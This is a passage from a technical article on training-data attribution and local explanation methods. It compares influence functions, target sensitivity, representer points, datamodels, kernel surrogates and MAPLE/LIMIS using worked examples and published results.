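| Friedman #1 (simulated regression) | 2,000 | 0.998 | −0.416 | 0.02 |
| MAGIC (telescope events) | 14,265 | 1.000 | −0.203 | −0.08 |
| HIGGS (particle collisions) | 1,000,000 | 0.991 | −0.208 | 0.03 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 2,000 | 0.924 | −0.203 | −0.37 |

The test measured the effect of changing a training point's label, whereas influence functions estimate the effect of changing its weight, so the negative scores do not show that influence functions are inaccurate. Geertsema and Geertsema say that influence functions measure the effect of weight changes correctly. For squared error, the R² of influence also depends on the units of the labels, because the calculation multiplies a label change by a residual. The correlations are more informative, and they are close to zero on the first three datasets. On MNIST, the correlation would be +0.37 under the opposite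 sign convention, but R² would still be negative.

The test conditions also favoured J. Every refit started from the trained weights and continued until the gradient was almost zero, which avoided the diverging training runs and random starts that make retraining hard to predict for larger networks. The calculation also used the exact Hessian. Replacing it with the Gauss–Newton approximation lowered the R² of J to between 0.93 and 0.96 on the first three datasets and to 0.74 on MNIST. The results are strong evidence that J is the right derivative for a network trained to convergence, but they do not show how well it predicts the outcome of retraining from scratch.

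Geertsema and Geertsema also tested changing many labels at once. They used a dataset of California house prices that records every value above $500,000 as $500,001, and asked how a model's predictions would change if those recorded values were 5% to 50% higher. Across 5,160 held-out areas, J predicted these changes with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00, and influence with an R² between 0.21 and 0.27. Influence did better than in the single-label tests, but it missed most of the change in the areas whose predictions changed most.

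Where both J and influence are available, J holds more information. Influence is J multiplied by the residuals, so J can't be recovered from influence at points where the residual is zero. J is also no harder to compute. On the HIGGS data, computing the sensitivities of one prediction to all one million labels took under 0.2 seconds, after less than five minutes of preparation.

### Sums of similarities to training points

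A neural network's prediction can also be a weighted sum of its similarities to the training points. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, derive such a sum from the last layer. This layer computes the raw output s(x) = w·φ(x), where φ(x) lists the features that the earlier layers produce. If training adds a penalty λ‖w‖² to the average loss, the gradient with respect to w is zero only when

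w = (1/2λn) Σ rᵢ φ(xᵢ).

Substituting this into the raw output gives

s(x) = Σ αᵢ φ(xᵢ)·φ(x), with αᵢ = rᵢ/(2λn).

This form applies to squared error and logistic loss. For other losses, the negative of the loss derivative replaces the residual. A training point has a large term if its features resemble the query's and the model fits it poorly. Yeh and colleagues call points with positive terms excitatory and those with negative terms inhibitory. In one example, a network misclassified an antelope as a deer. The most inhibitory training images showed antelopes alongside other animals and were labeled as the other animal.

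The decomposition applies to the score before the network converts it to a probability, and it requires the penalty and a fully converged last layer. For a network trained without the penalty, Yeh and colleagues retrain the last layer to imitate the original outputs. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, the correlation between the retrained and original outputs was almost 1. The features φ stay fixed, so the terms leave out each training point's effect on the earlier layers.

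Two weighted sums over the training points can both equal a prediction exactly but give each point a different contribution. For example, fitting the model wx to the points (1, 1) and (2, 3) by minimising half the sum of the squared residuals and w² gives w = 7/6. At x = 1, the weighted sum of labels is 0.17 + 1.00, and the weighted sum of similarities is −0.17 + 1.33. Both equal the prediction of 1.17, but the first point raises the prediction in the first sum and lowers it in the second. The first sum describes how the prediction responds to a change in the labels, and the second describes how the residuals balance the penalty that pulls w towards zero.

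Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023), in *Sample Based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, try to narrow the choice of scores with axioms. They prove that, under five conditions, every score is the product of a training-point weight that doesn't depend on the query and a similarity between the training point and the query. A sixth condition requires the scores to add up to the prediction. The result does not determine the similarity measure. Both representer points and influence functions have this product form. For influence functions, the weight is the residual (or its equivalent for other losses), and the similarity is ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀH⁻¹∇f(x).

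Experiments by Tsai and colleagues support the concern about small residuals. They trained small image classifiers, removed up to 10% of the training points that a method scored as most harmful to a prediction, and measured how much the prediction's score rose. With the influence-function similarity, weights taken from the end of training gave an average rise of 2.56 on handwritten digits and 3.02 on colour photographs. Weights accumulated throughout training gave 3.66 and 3.46. They suggest that the loss gradients carry less information once training has converged.

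### Regressing predictions on training subsets

The sums so far all come from one trained model, whereas a datamodel describes how the learning procedure responds to different training sets. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) train many networks on random subsets of the data and record each network's output on the same query. They then fit a linear regression to these outputs, in which variable j is 1 if training point j was in the subset and 0 otherwise. A penalty on the size of the coefficients sets many of them to zero.

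The regression needs many trained networks. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on random halves of the data and used the same networks for every query. They measured the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. On new random subsets, the linear predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the average margins of networks trained on those subsets.

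The coefficients also help find training images a prediction depends on. For half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 chosen training images, or 0.4% of the data, was enough to make the prediction wrong. Mislabeling 35 chosen images had the same effect.

A datamodel coefficient measures the average effect of including a point when many of the others are missing, so it differs from a leave-one-out influence. The difference is large for duplicates. In the earlier example with two copies of (3, 9), the prediction at x = 2 is 5.24 with both copies, 5 with one and 3.67 with neither. A linear regression over the four possible subsets of the two copies gives each copy a coefficient of 0.78, which reflects their importance better than the leave-one-out change of 0.24. The regression's predictions are still wrong by 0.27 for all four subsets, because the second copy adds less than the first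 and a linear function has to treat their effects as additive.

| Linear description | Variables | When it is exact |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares, kernel ridge, boosting with squared error | Training labels | Always, but for boosting only if the splits stay fixed |
| Target sensitivity J | Small changes in labels | In the limit of small changes |
| Influence function | Small changes in the weights of points | In the limit of small changes |
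| Representer points | Similarities to training points | With a penalised, fully converged last layer |
| Datamodel | Presence or absence of each point | Only if the effects of points add up |

### How far linearity over subsets holds

*Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (Zhang, Duan and Zhang, 2026) covers the case where effects are not additive. It treats the outcome as a function of which points, or groups of points, are in the training set. A linear regression over random subsets estimates the slope of this function plus a correction for interactions. If each point has a 50% chance of inclusion, the correction for point j is minus half the sum of its interactions with the others. In the example with duplicates, the slope is 0.235 and the interaction is −1.098, so the formula gives a coefficient of 0.235 + 0.549 = 0.784, which matches the regression.

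When the interactions are close to zero, the linear coefficients and influence functions agree. Zhang, Duan and Zhang confirmed this on a simple classification problem, where the correlation with leave-one-out retraining was 0.98 for the linear coefficients and 0.97 for influence functions.

For harder cases, a kernel surrogate predicts the outcome for a new subset of training points from the outcomes for subsets already tried, giving more weight to subsets that share more points with the new one. The effect of one point can therefore depend on which others are present. Approximating the network by a linear function of its parameters avoids retraining for every subset, with average errors of 0.4% to 2.4% in the reported tests.

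The surrogates were compared by the rank correlation between predicted and actual performance for new training subsets. In the arithmetic tasks, a small transformer was trained to compute the remainder when a + b or a² + ab + b² is divided by 97. In the robot task, the subsets differed in which of ten manipulation tasks they included.

| Task | Influence functions | Linear surrogate | Kernel surrogate |
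|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Quadratic | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Robot manipulation | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

The kernel surrogate had the highest average each time, but the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Its standard deviation was 0.12 on addition, and both surrogates had one of 0.04 on the robot tasks. Results differed more between problems than between surrogates. A linear surrogate works fairly well for the robot tasks but poorly for addition, where even the kernel surrogate leaves most of the ranking unexplained. The correlation above 0.99 for datamodels is not directly comparable, because it comes from image classification and averages over repeated training runs.

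The training method also affects how well a linear surrogate fits. On the quadratic task, the curvature of the loss surface kept growing under ordinary gradient descent, and the linear surrogate's score eventually fell to 0.01. The score stayed roughly constant with training methods that limit curvature. The kernel surrogate remained accurate in both cases.

The kernel surrogate fits better but is harder to interpret, because it has no single coefficient for each training point. To rank the points, Zhang and colleagues score each one by averaging the surrogate's predictions over random subsets that contain it. This again reduces each point to one number, which hides the interactions that the kernel surrogate was meant to capture.

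## From training-point influence to feature coefficients

The influence-weighted fit gets feature coefficients by fitting a linear model to the black box's outputs at influential training points. If the black box's predictions are weighted sums of training labels, differentiating those weights with respect to the query's features also gives coefficients. These are the exact slopes at the query, rather than average slopes across several training points.

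### The influence-weighted fit

The influence-weighted fit has four steps:

1. Estimate the effect of removing each training point, f₋ⱼ(x₀) − f(x₀), by retraining, by an exact formula or with influence functions.
2. Turn each effect into a non-negative weight wⱼ. The simplest choice is its absolute value.
3. Run the black box on the training inputs to get its outputs f(xⱼ).
4. Choose the a and b that minimise Σ wⱼ (f(xⱼ) − a − b·(xⱼ − x₀))².

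Like any surrogate, the line is fitted to the model's outputs, not the labels. Fitting it to the labels would be especially harmful here because influential points often have large residuals.

No published paper seems to carry out all four steps, but each step is familiar. R Documentation's *LocalModel* describes a function that fits a weighted regression to a model's predictions at data points, with weights based on distance from the query. In *RL-LIM* (later called LIMIS), Yoon, Arık and Pfister (2019) also fit a simple model to the black box's outputs at training points. They mention influence functions as one way to weight data, but train a separate network to choose the weights. *Observation-specific explanations through scattered data approximation* (2024) chooses data points that let a surrogate reproduce the black box's outputs, without removing any points. MAPLE and ILIME are other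 closely related methods.

*Towards Aggregating Weighted Feature Attributions* (Bhatt, Ravikumar and Moura, 2019) combines influence with feature scores more directly. Its method, AVA, finds the k training points with the highest influence on a query and explains the model's prediction for each one. The explanations come from SHAP or from integrated gradients, which averages the model's slopes along a path from a baseline input. AVA then averages the k explanations, weighted by influence. The result describes the model's behaviour at those training points, which may differ from its behaviour at the query.

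They tested AVA with k = 10 by measuring what share of the features in a small decision tree each method also ranked as important. For one neural network trained on Titanic passenger records, the share was 63% for integrated gradients alone and 88% with AVA. They conclude that AVA always matches or beats the original methods, but their results include exceptions, such as a nearest-neighbour classifier of iris flowers for which AVA lowered SHAP's share from 95% to 85%. The test is also indirect, because the tree may rely on different features from the model that the method explains.

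### A worked example

A kernel smoother predicts a weighted average of nearby labels. Suppose a training point at distance |u| from the input gets a raw weight of 1 − |u|/1.5, or zero if |u| is more than 1.5. For the training points (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9), the raw weights at x₀ = 1 are 1/3, 1, 1/3 and 0. The smoother divides these by their total to get 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, so it predicts 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.4.

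Removing (2, 4) leaves raw weights of 1/3 and 1 on the labels 0 and 1, so the prediction becomes 0.75, a change of −0.65. The table gives the same calculation for every point, along with the smoother's output at that point.

| Training point | Weight in the prediction at x = 1 | Effect of removal | Weight in the fit | Smoother's output f(xⱼ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.2 | +0.35 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
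| (1, 1) | 0.6 | +0.60 | 0.60 | 1.40 |
| (2, 4) | 0.2 | −0.65 | 0.65 | 4.40 |
| (3, 9) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7.75 |

The influence-weighted fit is 1.96 + 2.19(x − 1), and a fit with equal weights has a slope of 2.55. The smoother's output rises from 1.25 at x = 0.9 to 1.58 at x = 1.1, a slope of 1.67. Influence weighting therefore helps, mainly by dropping the distant point (3, 9), but the slope is still 31% too steep. The fitted line also gives 1.96 at the query, which is higher than the correct value of 1.4.

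The line's slope is wrong, but it still scores well on a standard measure of fit. It accounts for 94% of the weighted variance in the smoother's outputs at the training points, because those outputs rise steadily from 0.25 to 4.40. The error is visible only in the smoother's outputs closer to the query.

With one feature, the fitted slope is always a weighted average of the slopes between pairs of training points. The pair i and j has weight wᵢwⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ)². In the example, the pairs contribute as follows:

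| Pair of inputs | Slope between the smoother's outputs | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1.15 | 14% |
| 1 and 2 | 3.00 | 26% |
| 0 and 2 | 2.08 | 60% |

Distant pairs have more effect on the slope because the formula squares the distance. An influential point far from the query therefore affects the slope through both its large weight and its distance. If the model's slope changes by at most M per unit of x, and every point with positive weight is within a distance R of the query, the fitted slope is wrong by at most M × R. Influence weighting can guarantee an accurate slope only if it keeps this product small.

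### Slopes from differentiated weights

Suppose a model's prediction is exactly a weighted sum of the training labels, f(x) = Σ Kⱼ(x) yⱼ. The labels do not change as the query moves, so the slope is

f′(x) = Σ Kⱼ′(x) yⱼ,

where Kⱼ′(x) is the rate at which the weight on label j changes with x. With several features, the same calculation for each feature gives its coefficient.

For the least-squares line through the four points, the weights change at rates of −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 at every query. Multiplying these rates by the labels and adding gives −0.1 + 0.4 + 2.7 = 3, the slope of the line. For the kernel smoother, moving the query from 0.9 to 1.1 lowers the weight on (0, 0) from 0.25 to 0.167 and raises the weight on (2, 4) from 0.167 to 0.25. The weight on (1, 1) is 0.583 at both ends. Moving 0.083 of weight from a label of 0 to a label of 4 raises the prediction by 0.33, and dividing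 by the interval's length of 0.2 gives the slope of 1.67. The example uses a short interval because the smoother has a corner at x = 1, where its slope jumps from 1.44 to 1.76.

The rates also show how the slope depends on the training labels. Raising the label of (2, 4) by one unit would raise the smoother's slope between 0.9 and 1.1 by 0.42, as would lowering the label of (0, 0) by one unit. Changing the label of (1, 1) would not affect the slope, even though that point has the largest weight in the prediction, so a point that strongly influences a prediction can have no influence on a feature's coefficient.

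For a model that is not exactly linear in the labels, the weighted sum needs an extra term. Geertsema and Geertsema write the prediction as

f(x) ≈ Σ J(x, j) yⱼ + a(x),

where J(x, j) is the target sensitivity and the offset a(x) is whatever makes the two sides equal for the current labels. The offset usually changes with x, so the slope is

f′(x) = Σ J′(x, j) yⱼ + a′(x).

Leaving out the last term can cause a large error. Suppose the model is f(x) = e^(θx), and a single training point at x = 1 has the label 4. Fitting it exactly gives f(x) = 4ˣ, whose slope at x = 2 is 22.2. The target sensitivity is x × 4ˣ⁻¹, and multiplying its slope at x = 2 by the label gives 60.4. The difference is the slope of the offset, 4ˣ(1 − x), which is −38.2 at the same point.

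For general models, the benefit of this method is the terms J′(x, j), which measure how each coefficient would respond to each training label. The method does not provide a new way to calculate the slope, because the offset is f(x) minus the weighted sum, and differentiating it requires the slope of f itself. Software that can calculate that slope can report it directly. For a neural network, calculating the J′(x, j) terms takes one Hessian solve per feature instead of one per query, since each feature changes the gradient of the prediction differently.

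For decision trees and boosted trees, the exact slope is zero almost everywhere, so the influence-weighted fit can be more informative. In the earlier boosting example, one tree with a learning rate of 0.5 gave outputs of 2, 2, 5 and 5 at the four training points. For the query at x = 2, multiplying target sensitivities by residuals gives influences of size 0.25, 0.125, 0.375 and 1.5. The exact slope at this query is zero. The weighted fit has a slope of 1.01, which describes the overall rise across the step but not the effect of a small change in x.

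For a single regression tree with fixed splits, the fitted slope is also zero, because only the training points in the query's leaf have any influence and the tree gives the same output for all of them.

### A model that fits its training data exactly

Fitting a quadratic to the four points by least squares gives x², which passes through all of them. Every residual is therefore zero, and so is every removal effect. The weights in the influence-weighted fit are then all zero, so every line minimises the weighted sum.

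Differentiating the weights still gives the correct slope, which is 2x for the function x². At x = 1.5, the weights on the labels change at rates of −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which gives a slope of 3. At x = 1, the rates are −0.55, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.05, and the slope is 2.

Neural networks often fit their training data almost exactly, leaving only small residuals. Because influence is target sensitivity times the residual, the relative weights depend on which residuals are still the largest when training stops. The points with the largest residuals may be mislabelled or unusual examples that have little to do with the query. If all the residuals shrank by the same factor, the fitted line would not change, because every weight would be multiplied by the same number.

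### The argument for weighting by influence

Distance is the usual way to decide which inputs are local, but it depends on the units and weights of the features. Yoon and colleagues note that Euclidean distance can give LIME poor fidelity and that the results can be very sensitive to feature scaling. Influence seems to avoid the need to choose a scale. In ordinary least squares, for example, measuring income in dollars instead of thousands of dollars changes the distances between applicants but not their influence on one another's predictions. Influence also reflects what the model learned, so it might identify inputs that the model treats as similar even when they look different.

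For this to produce an accurate local slope, we would want four premises to hold:

1. The training points with the most influence on f(x₀) lie near x₀.
2. They vary in enough directions to determine a coefficient for each feature.
3. The black box is nearly linear across them.
4. The sign of a point's influence does not matter, so its absolute value is a suitable weight.

Most tests of these premises measure influence on the loss at the query rather than on the prediction. For a model with a single output, the two influences differ to first order by a factor that is the same for every training point, so both rank the training points in the same order by absolute size.

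### Influence and distance

Koh and Liang compare influence with Euclidean distance for logistic regression, with labels y of +1 or −1. If σ is the S-shaped function that turns scores into probabilities, the influence of a training point (x, y) on the loss at a query (x₀, y₀) is

−y₀ y σ(−y₀ θ·x₀) σ(−y θ·x) x₀ᵀ H⁻¹ x.

When all the inputs have the same length, the nearest neighbours of x₀ are the points with the largest x₀·x. Influence differs from this measure of nearness because it also depends on the size of the training point's residual, σ(−y θ·x), and on the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹. The inverse Hessian gives more influence to points in directions where the rest of the data varies little, because few other points constrain θ there.

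Koh and Liang tested the roles of the residual and H⁻¹ on a model that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the residual, the formula overestimated the influence of many training images that the model already fitted well. Many training 7s made the model less confident in recognising a new 7, but without H⁻¹ the formula counted them all as helpful.

"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" also compares two image classifiers trained on 900 images of dogs and 900 of fish. The first is a support vector machine with a radial basis function kernel, which compares images by the distance between their pixels. A training image's influence on a prediction fell to almost nothing as its pixel distance from the test image grew. The second is Inception, a deep network in which only the top layer was trained. Its influences were much less related to pixel distance, and some of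 the most helpful training images for classifying a fish were dogs that the network represented very differently from that fish.

The premise that influential points are nearby therefore depends on the type of model. It holds for the kernel smoother by design, since points more than 1.5 away have no effect. It is less plausible for models in which all the training data determine a shared set of parameters. The image comparison used one test image, which both classifiers got right, so we can't infer from it how often each pattern occurs.

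Outliers are a more systematic problem. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, found that the same few training examples are often the most influential for many queries. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and found the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 test images. Only 4,869 different images filled the 50,000 places on these lists. The network gave these images an average probability of only 0.51 for their correct class, so many of them were poorly fitted.

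Removing such images changes the whole model, so they affect many predictions. They would receive large weights in the surrogates for many unrelated queries. Those surrogates would then be fitted to much the same points and have similar coefficients, even if the black box behaved differently around each query.

Another option is to measure distance between the model's internal features. *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method* (Yadav and Chaudhuri, 2021) compares a network's prediction for a test image with the label of the nearest training image, measuring distance in each layer's features. With final-layer features, the prediction and label matched for 99.8% of handwritten digits and 88% of CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 96% and 33% with first-layer features. Nearness in the final layer is therefore a fairly good sign that the network will assign two inputs to the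 same class.

They then removed the nearest neighbours of test images and retrained the network, and did the same with the most influential training images. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images whose predicted class changed.

| Images removed per test image | Nearest neighbours | Most influential |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.2% | 23% |
| 5 | 23.2% | 19% |
| 10 | 22.8% | 22% |
| 15 | 23.4% | 19% |
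| 20 | 19.5% | 21% |

Yadav and Chaudhuri suspect that the results are similar because they searched for influential images in a sample of only 1,000. Random variation between training runs may be a bigger factor. Removing 20 images changed no more predictions than removing one, and the average loss on the test images fell slightly after the removals. Retraining on the full dataset would show how many predictions change when no images are removed. Without that check, the experiment gives little reason to prefer either way of choosing points.

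### Too few directions

A linear surrogate with d features needs at least d + 1 training points with positive weight, and they must vary in every feature. An experiment by Koh and Liang shows how influence can fail to provide such points. They trained a logistic regression on about 20,000 diabetic patients, with 127 features, to predict whether a patient would return to hospital. They had removed all but four of the children from the training data, and three of those four were readmitted. The model then misclassified many children in the test data.

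For one of these children, the four children in the training data were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. This diagnoses the error well. The model's coefficients did not make the problem obvious, because 14 features had larger coefficients than the indicator for being a child.

However, a surrogate fitted to those four patients would be useless, because four points cannot determine 128 coefficients. The feature behind the error, the indicator for being a child, is also the same for all four, so the fit could not separate its effect from the intercept. Including the other patients might supply the missing variation, but the result would then depend on thousands of points that each have little influence. Koh and Liang instead found the feature by calculating how the loss for the misclassified child would respond to changes in the features of the four training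 children.

Influential points can also be nearly identical. In a simulated example from *DIVINE* (Bhatt, Chien and colleagues, 2021), the five most influential points all lie in one small region, and none are in another cluster. This example concerns influence on the whole model, but *DIVINE* reports a similar pattern for a single misclassified clothing image. Its method chooses a set S of training points that maximises I(S) + γR(S), where I(S) is the sum of the points' influences, R(S) is larger when the points differ more, and γ sets the weight on R(S).

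More diverse points would make the coefficients easier to determine, but they would usually be farther apart, so the black box would be less likely to be linear across them. A penalty on large coefficients would give a unique solution without adding points, but where the data don't determine the coefficients, they would reflect the penalty rather than the black box.

### Curvature and sign

If the black box were exactly linear across the chosen points, any positive weights would give the same coefficients, as long as the points varied enough to determine them. Influence can therefore improve the fit only by selecting a region where the model is closer to linear, or by weighting the points so that their errors balance better. It guarantees neither, because it measures how the model responds to changes in its training set, not how a fixed model's output curves as its input changes.

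Classifiers are especially prone to this problem because influential points may lie on the other side of the decision boundary. Suppose a model's output is 1/(1 + e^(−4x)) and the query is at x = 1, where the output is 0.98 and the slope is 0.07. If an influential training point lies at x = −1, where the output is 0.02, the line through the two points has a slope of 0.48. That slope reflects the contrast between the classes and is nearly seven times the model's slope at the query. Fitting the surrogate to the log-odds would remove the error here, but only because this model's log-odds are exactly linear.

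Dropping the sign is easier to justify, because least squares needs non-negative weights. If we used the signed effects +0.35, +0.60 and −0.65 in the kernel example, the weighted sum of squares would have no minimum, because making the line steeper would keep lowering it. Keeping only the points that lower the prediction, (0, 0) and (1, 1), gives a slope of 1.15. Only (2, 4) raises the prediction, and one point cannot determine a slope.

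Taking the absolute value of the influence discards its sign, which carries information. *AIDE* (2024), a method that explains predictions with training examples, uses the sign to separate examples that support a prediction from those that oppose it. In the kernel smoother, the sign depends on whether a point's label is above or below the prediction. That doesn't directly affect whether the model's output at that point helps to estimate the slope, so the fit can ignore the sign. But the size of the influence also depends on the difference between the label and the prediction, so the same argument casts doubt on using the size.

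### Possible repairs and their costs

Relative influence is meant to reduce the effect of outliers. Barshan and colleagues ask which training point has the greatest effect on the query for a given small change in the model. When they measure the change by the distance that the parameters move, the score becomes

I(x₀, j) / ‖H⁻¹ ∇L(zⱼ, θ̂)‖,

where the denominator measures how far the parameters move when point j gets more weight. A second version divides by √I(j, j), the square root of the point's influence on its own loss. On CIFAR-10, relative influence raised the number of different images among the top fives from 4,869 to 26,430, and their average probability for the correct class from 0.51 to 0.93.

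For a model with one output and squared error or logistic loss, relative influence has a simple relation to target sensitivity because the residual's size cancels between the numerator and the denominator. For least squares, the second version ranks training points by |K(x₀, j)|/√K(j, j), which is target sensitivity divided by the square root of leverage. For the straight line through the four points, the scores at x = 2 are 0.12, 0.37, 0.55 and 0.48. The point at the query, (2, 4), ranks first, whereas ordinary influence ranks (3, 9) first.

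The main drawback of relative influence is the computation needed to calculate the denominator for every training point. Barshan and colleagues use further approximations for larger networks. Relative influence also no longer estimates the effect of removing a point, and it is undefined when the residual is zero.

Target sensitivity avoids the division by zero and takes no more computation than ordinary influence. For the quadratic at x = 1, the sensitivities to the four labels are 0.15, 0.55, 0.45 and −0.15, so their absolute values can serve as weights. However, these weights are still not local, and they give a slope of 3.03, compared with 3 for equal weights and a true slope of 2. The straight line has the same problem, since its prediction at x = 2 is more sensitive to the label of (3, 9) than to the label of (2, 4).

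Multiplying each influence by a weight that falls with distance ensures that the fit is local. But it requires choosing a distance measure and width, which using influence was meant to avoid, and including influence may then give a worse result than using the distance weight alone. The table compares the options for the kernel smoother at x = 1, using the smoother's own kernel as the distance weight.

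| Weights on the training points | Fitted slope |
|---|---|
| Equal | 2.55 |
| Influence × distance kernel | 2.26 |
| Influence | 2.19 |
| Distance kernel alone | 2.08 |
| Target sensitivity | 2.08 |
| Smoother's own slope from 0.9 to 1.1 | 1.67 |

Weighting by distance alone does better than weighting by influence, and combining them does worse than either. Target sensitivity matches the distance kernel because a kernel smoother's weights on the labels come directly from that kernel. The combination does badly because, although (2, 4) and (0, 0) are equally far from the query, influence gives (2, 4) almost twice the weight, and the smoother rises faster on the (2, 4) side.

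A narrower kernel would not close the remaining gap. The nearest other training points are one unit from the query, so a kernel of width 1 or less gives weight only to the training point at the query and leaves the slope undetermined. For the same reason, no weighting of the four points can isolate what the smoother does between 0.9 and 1.1. Running the smoother on those two inputs gives the slope of 1.67 directly, but neither input is a training point.

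## Methods that fit the linear model to selected training points

Several published methods resemble the influence-weighted fit, but they weight training points by other measures, such as how similar a point is to the query or how much it helps the surrogate. None of them removes a training point and retrains the black box.

| Method | Inputs used to fit the surrogate | How the method chooses or weights them |
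|---|---|---|
| MAPLE | Training points | How often each one shares a leaf with the query in a random forest |
| LIMIS | Training points | A neural network trained to make the surrogate match the black box |
| ILIME | Perturbed inputs | Their effect on the surrogate's own fit, according to later papers |
| SLISE | Data points | Whether they lie close to a line through the query |
| Dual method | Mixtures of training points near the query | Random sampling |

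### MAPLE: training points in the same leaf as the query

Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar (2018), in *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations*, use a random forest to decide which training points are neighbours of the query. Their method, MAPLE, runs the black box on the training inputs and trains a forest to predict its outputs. Each training point gets the weight that it has in the forest's own prediction for the query, averaged over the T trees:

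w(x₀, j) = (1/T) Σₜ cₜ(x₀, j) / nₜ(x₀),

where cₜ(x₀, j) is 1 if point j is in the query's leaf in tree t and 0 otherwise, and nₜ(x₀) is the number of training points in that leaf. These weights come from an earlier method called SILO.

MAPLE adds feature selection. It scores each feature by how much the splits on it reduce the variation in the outputs, counting only the first split in each tree. It then keeps the d highest-scoring features, choosing the d that predicts best on held-out data, and fits a weighted linear regression to them. MAPLE uses the same features for every query, so it can miss a feature that matters only in a small region.

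Suppose the black box is x², the query is at x = 1, and the training inputs are 0, 1, 2 and 3. The forest has two trees. The first splits between 1 and 2, so the query shares a leaf with 0 and 1, which get a weight of 1/2 each. The second splits between 2 and 3, so the query shares a leaf with 0, 1 and 2, which get 1/3 each. Averaging over the two trees gives the weights in the table. The last two columns describe the surrogate's value at the query.

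| Input and output | MAPLE weight | Change per unit change in this output | Change if the fit omits this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.42 | 0.27 | −0.53 |
| (1, 1) | 0.42 | 0.47 | +0.47 |
| (2, 4) | 0.17 | 0.27 | −0.53 |
| (3, 9) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fitted line, 1.53 + 1.8(x − 1), has a slope close to the correct value of 2, but the weights are a poor guide to each point's effect on the line. The point (0, 0) has 2.5 times the weight of (2, 4), yet omitting either one lowers the surrogate's value at the query by the same amount. The weights also don't measure influence on the black box, which is x² throughout.

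Plumb and colleagues describe MAPLE's weights as providing influence functions. This is most accurate when the explained model is itself a random forest and MAPLE uses the same trees. Even then, the weights are the forest's target sensitivities, if the splits stay fixed, and not its influences. For any other black box, the weights describe a forest that imitates it.

### MAPLE's fidelity

Plumb and colleagues compared MAPLE with LIME, which fits its linear model to perturbed inputs. The black box was a support vector regression model, trained on eight datasets in which every variable had a standard deviation of 1. They created five new inputs around each test point by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every feature. They measured how far the outputs of each method's linear model were from the black box's outputs at these new inputs.

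The new inputs are important because a constant surrogate equal to the black box's output at the query matches it perfectly there, yet contains no information about the features. The table gives root mean squared errors averaged over 25 trials.

| Dataset | Features | LIME | MAPLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autompgs | 8 | 0.282 | 0.150 |
| Happiness | 8 | 0.280 | 0.187 |
| Housing | 12 | 0.366 | 0.206 |
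| Winequality-red | 12 | 0.295 | 0.204 |
| Day | 15 | 0.242 | 0.170 |
| Music | 70 | 0.326 | 0.304 |
| Communities | 103 | 0.338 | 0.323 |
| Crimes | 103 | 0.183 | 0.232 |

MAPLE had lower error than LIME on every dataset except Crimes, where the difference was not statistically significant. This is good evidence that a local model fit to training points can be accurate, especially since the evaluation used artificial inputs like those LIME uses for fitting.

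MAPLE's advantage was much smaller on the datasets with many features. With a noise standard deviation of 0.25, LIME was significantly better on all three datasets with 70 or more features, and MAPLE on the four with 12 or fewer. Plumb and colleagues argue that this much noise makes the neighbourhood unreasonably large for a local explanation in high dimensions. With 103 features, a new input is typically 0.25 × √103, or about 2.5, from the query, compared with 0.7 for 8 features. The objection is reasonable, but the result still means that the better method depends on how far from the query the explanation has to hold.

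### MAPLE near a jump in the output

MAPLE's neighbourhoods adapt to the shape of the black-box function. In another experiment, Plumb and colleagues generated 200 points with five features, of which only the first affected the output, and trained a random forest on them. For queries across the range of the first feature, they then found the 20 training points with the largest MAPLE weights.

When the output rose at a constant rate, the 20 points were roughly centred on the query. When the output had a short, steep section, the points were closer together there than in the flat sections. When the output jumped at a single value, the neighbourhoods stopped at the jump, so almost all the neighbours of a query just below the jump were also below it.

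MAPLE's local fit can hide an important feature. Suppose the output is 0 when x is below 0.5 and 1 when x is above it, and the query is at 0.48. If all of MAPLE's neighbours are below 0.5, the coefficient for x is zero, although raising x by 0.03 would change the output from 0 to 1. A line fitted to points spread evenly from 0.38 to 0.58 has a slope of 7.2, which shows that x matters but predicts a change of only 0.22 for the same increase.

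MAPLE's neighbours can at least help reveal a nearby jump. Plumb and colleagues suggest plotting the neighbours' values for each feature, since there may be a jump nearby if the query is far from the centre of these values. They also suggest varying the feature and checking whether the neighbours change gradually or all at once. If the neighbours are centred on the query and change gradually, a zero coefficient is more likely to mean that the feature has no effect.

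### LIMIS: learning which points to use

MAPLE trains its forest to predict outputs, and the points that share a leaf are not necessarily the best ones for fitting a line. Yoon, Arik and Pfister (2022), in *LIMIS*, instead train a neural network to choose training points that make the surrogate match the black box. The method has four stages:

1. Train the black box, or use an existing one.
2. Run it on the training points and on a separate set of probe points, which serve as practice queries.
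3. Train the weight network. For each pair of a probe point and a training point, it takes the features of both and the black box's output at the training point. It returns the probability of selecting that training point.
4. For a new query, use these probabilities as weights and fit the surrogate.

During the third stage, LIMIS selects training points at random with the given probabilities and fits the surrogate to the selected points. It then calculates a loss for the probe point xᵖ, such as

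|f(xᵖ) − g(xᵖ)| + λ × (share of training points selected).

A larger λ leads the network to select fewer points. The fit is unreliable when there are too few points, but a simple surrogate cannot match the black box's local behaviour when there are too many. Yoon and colleagues choose λ by testing fidelity on held-out data.

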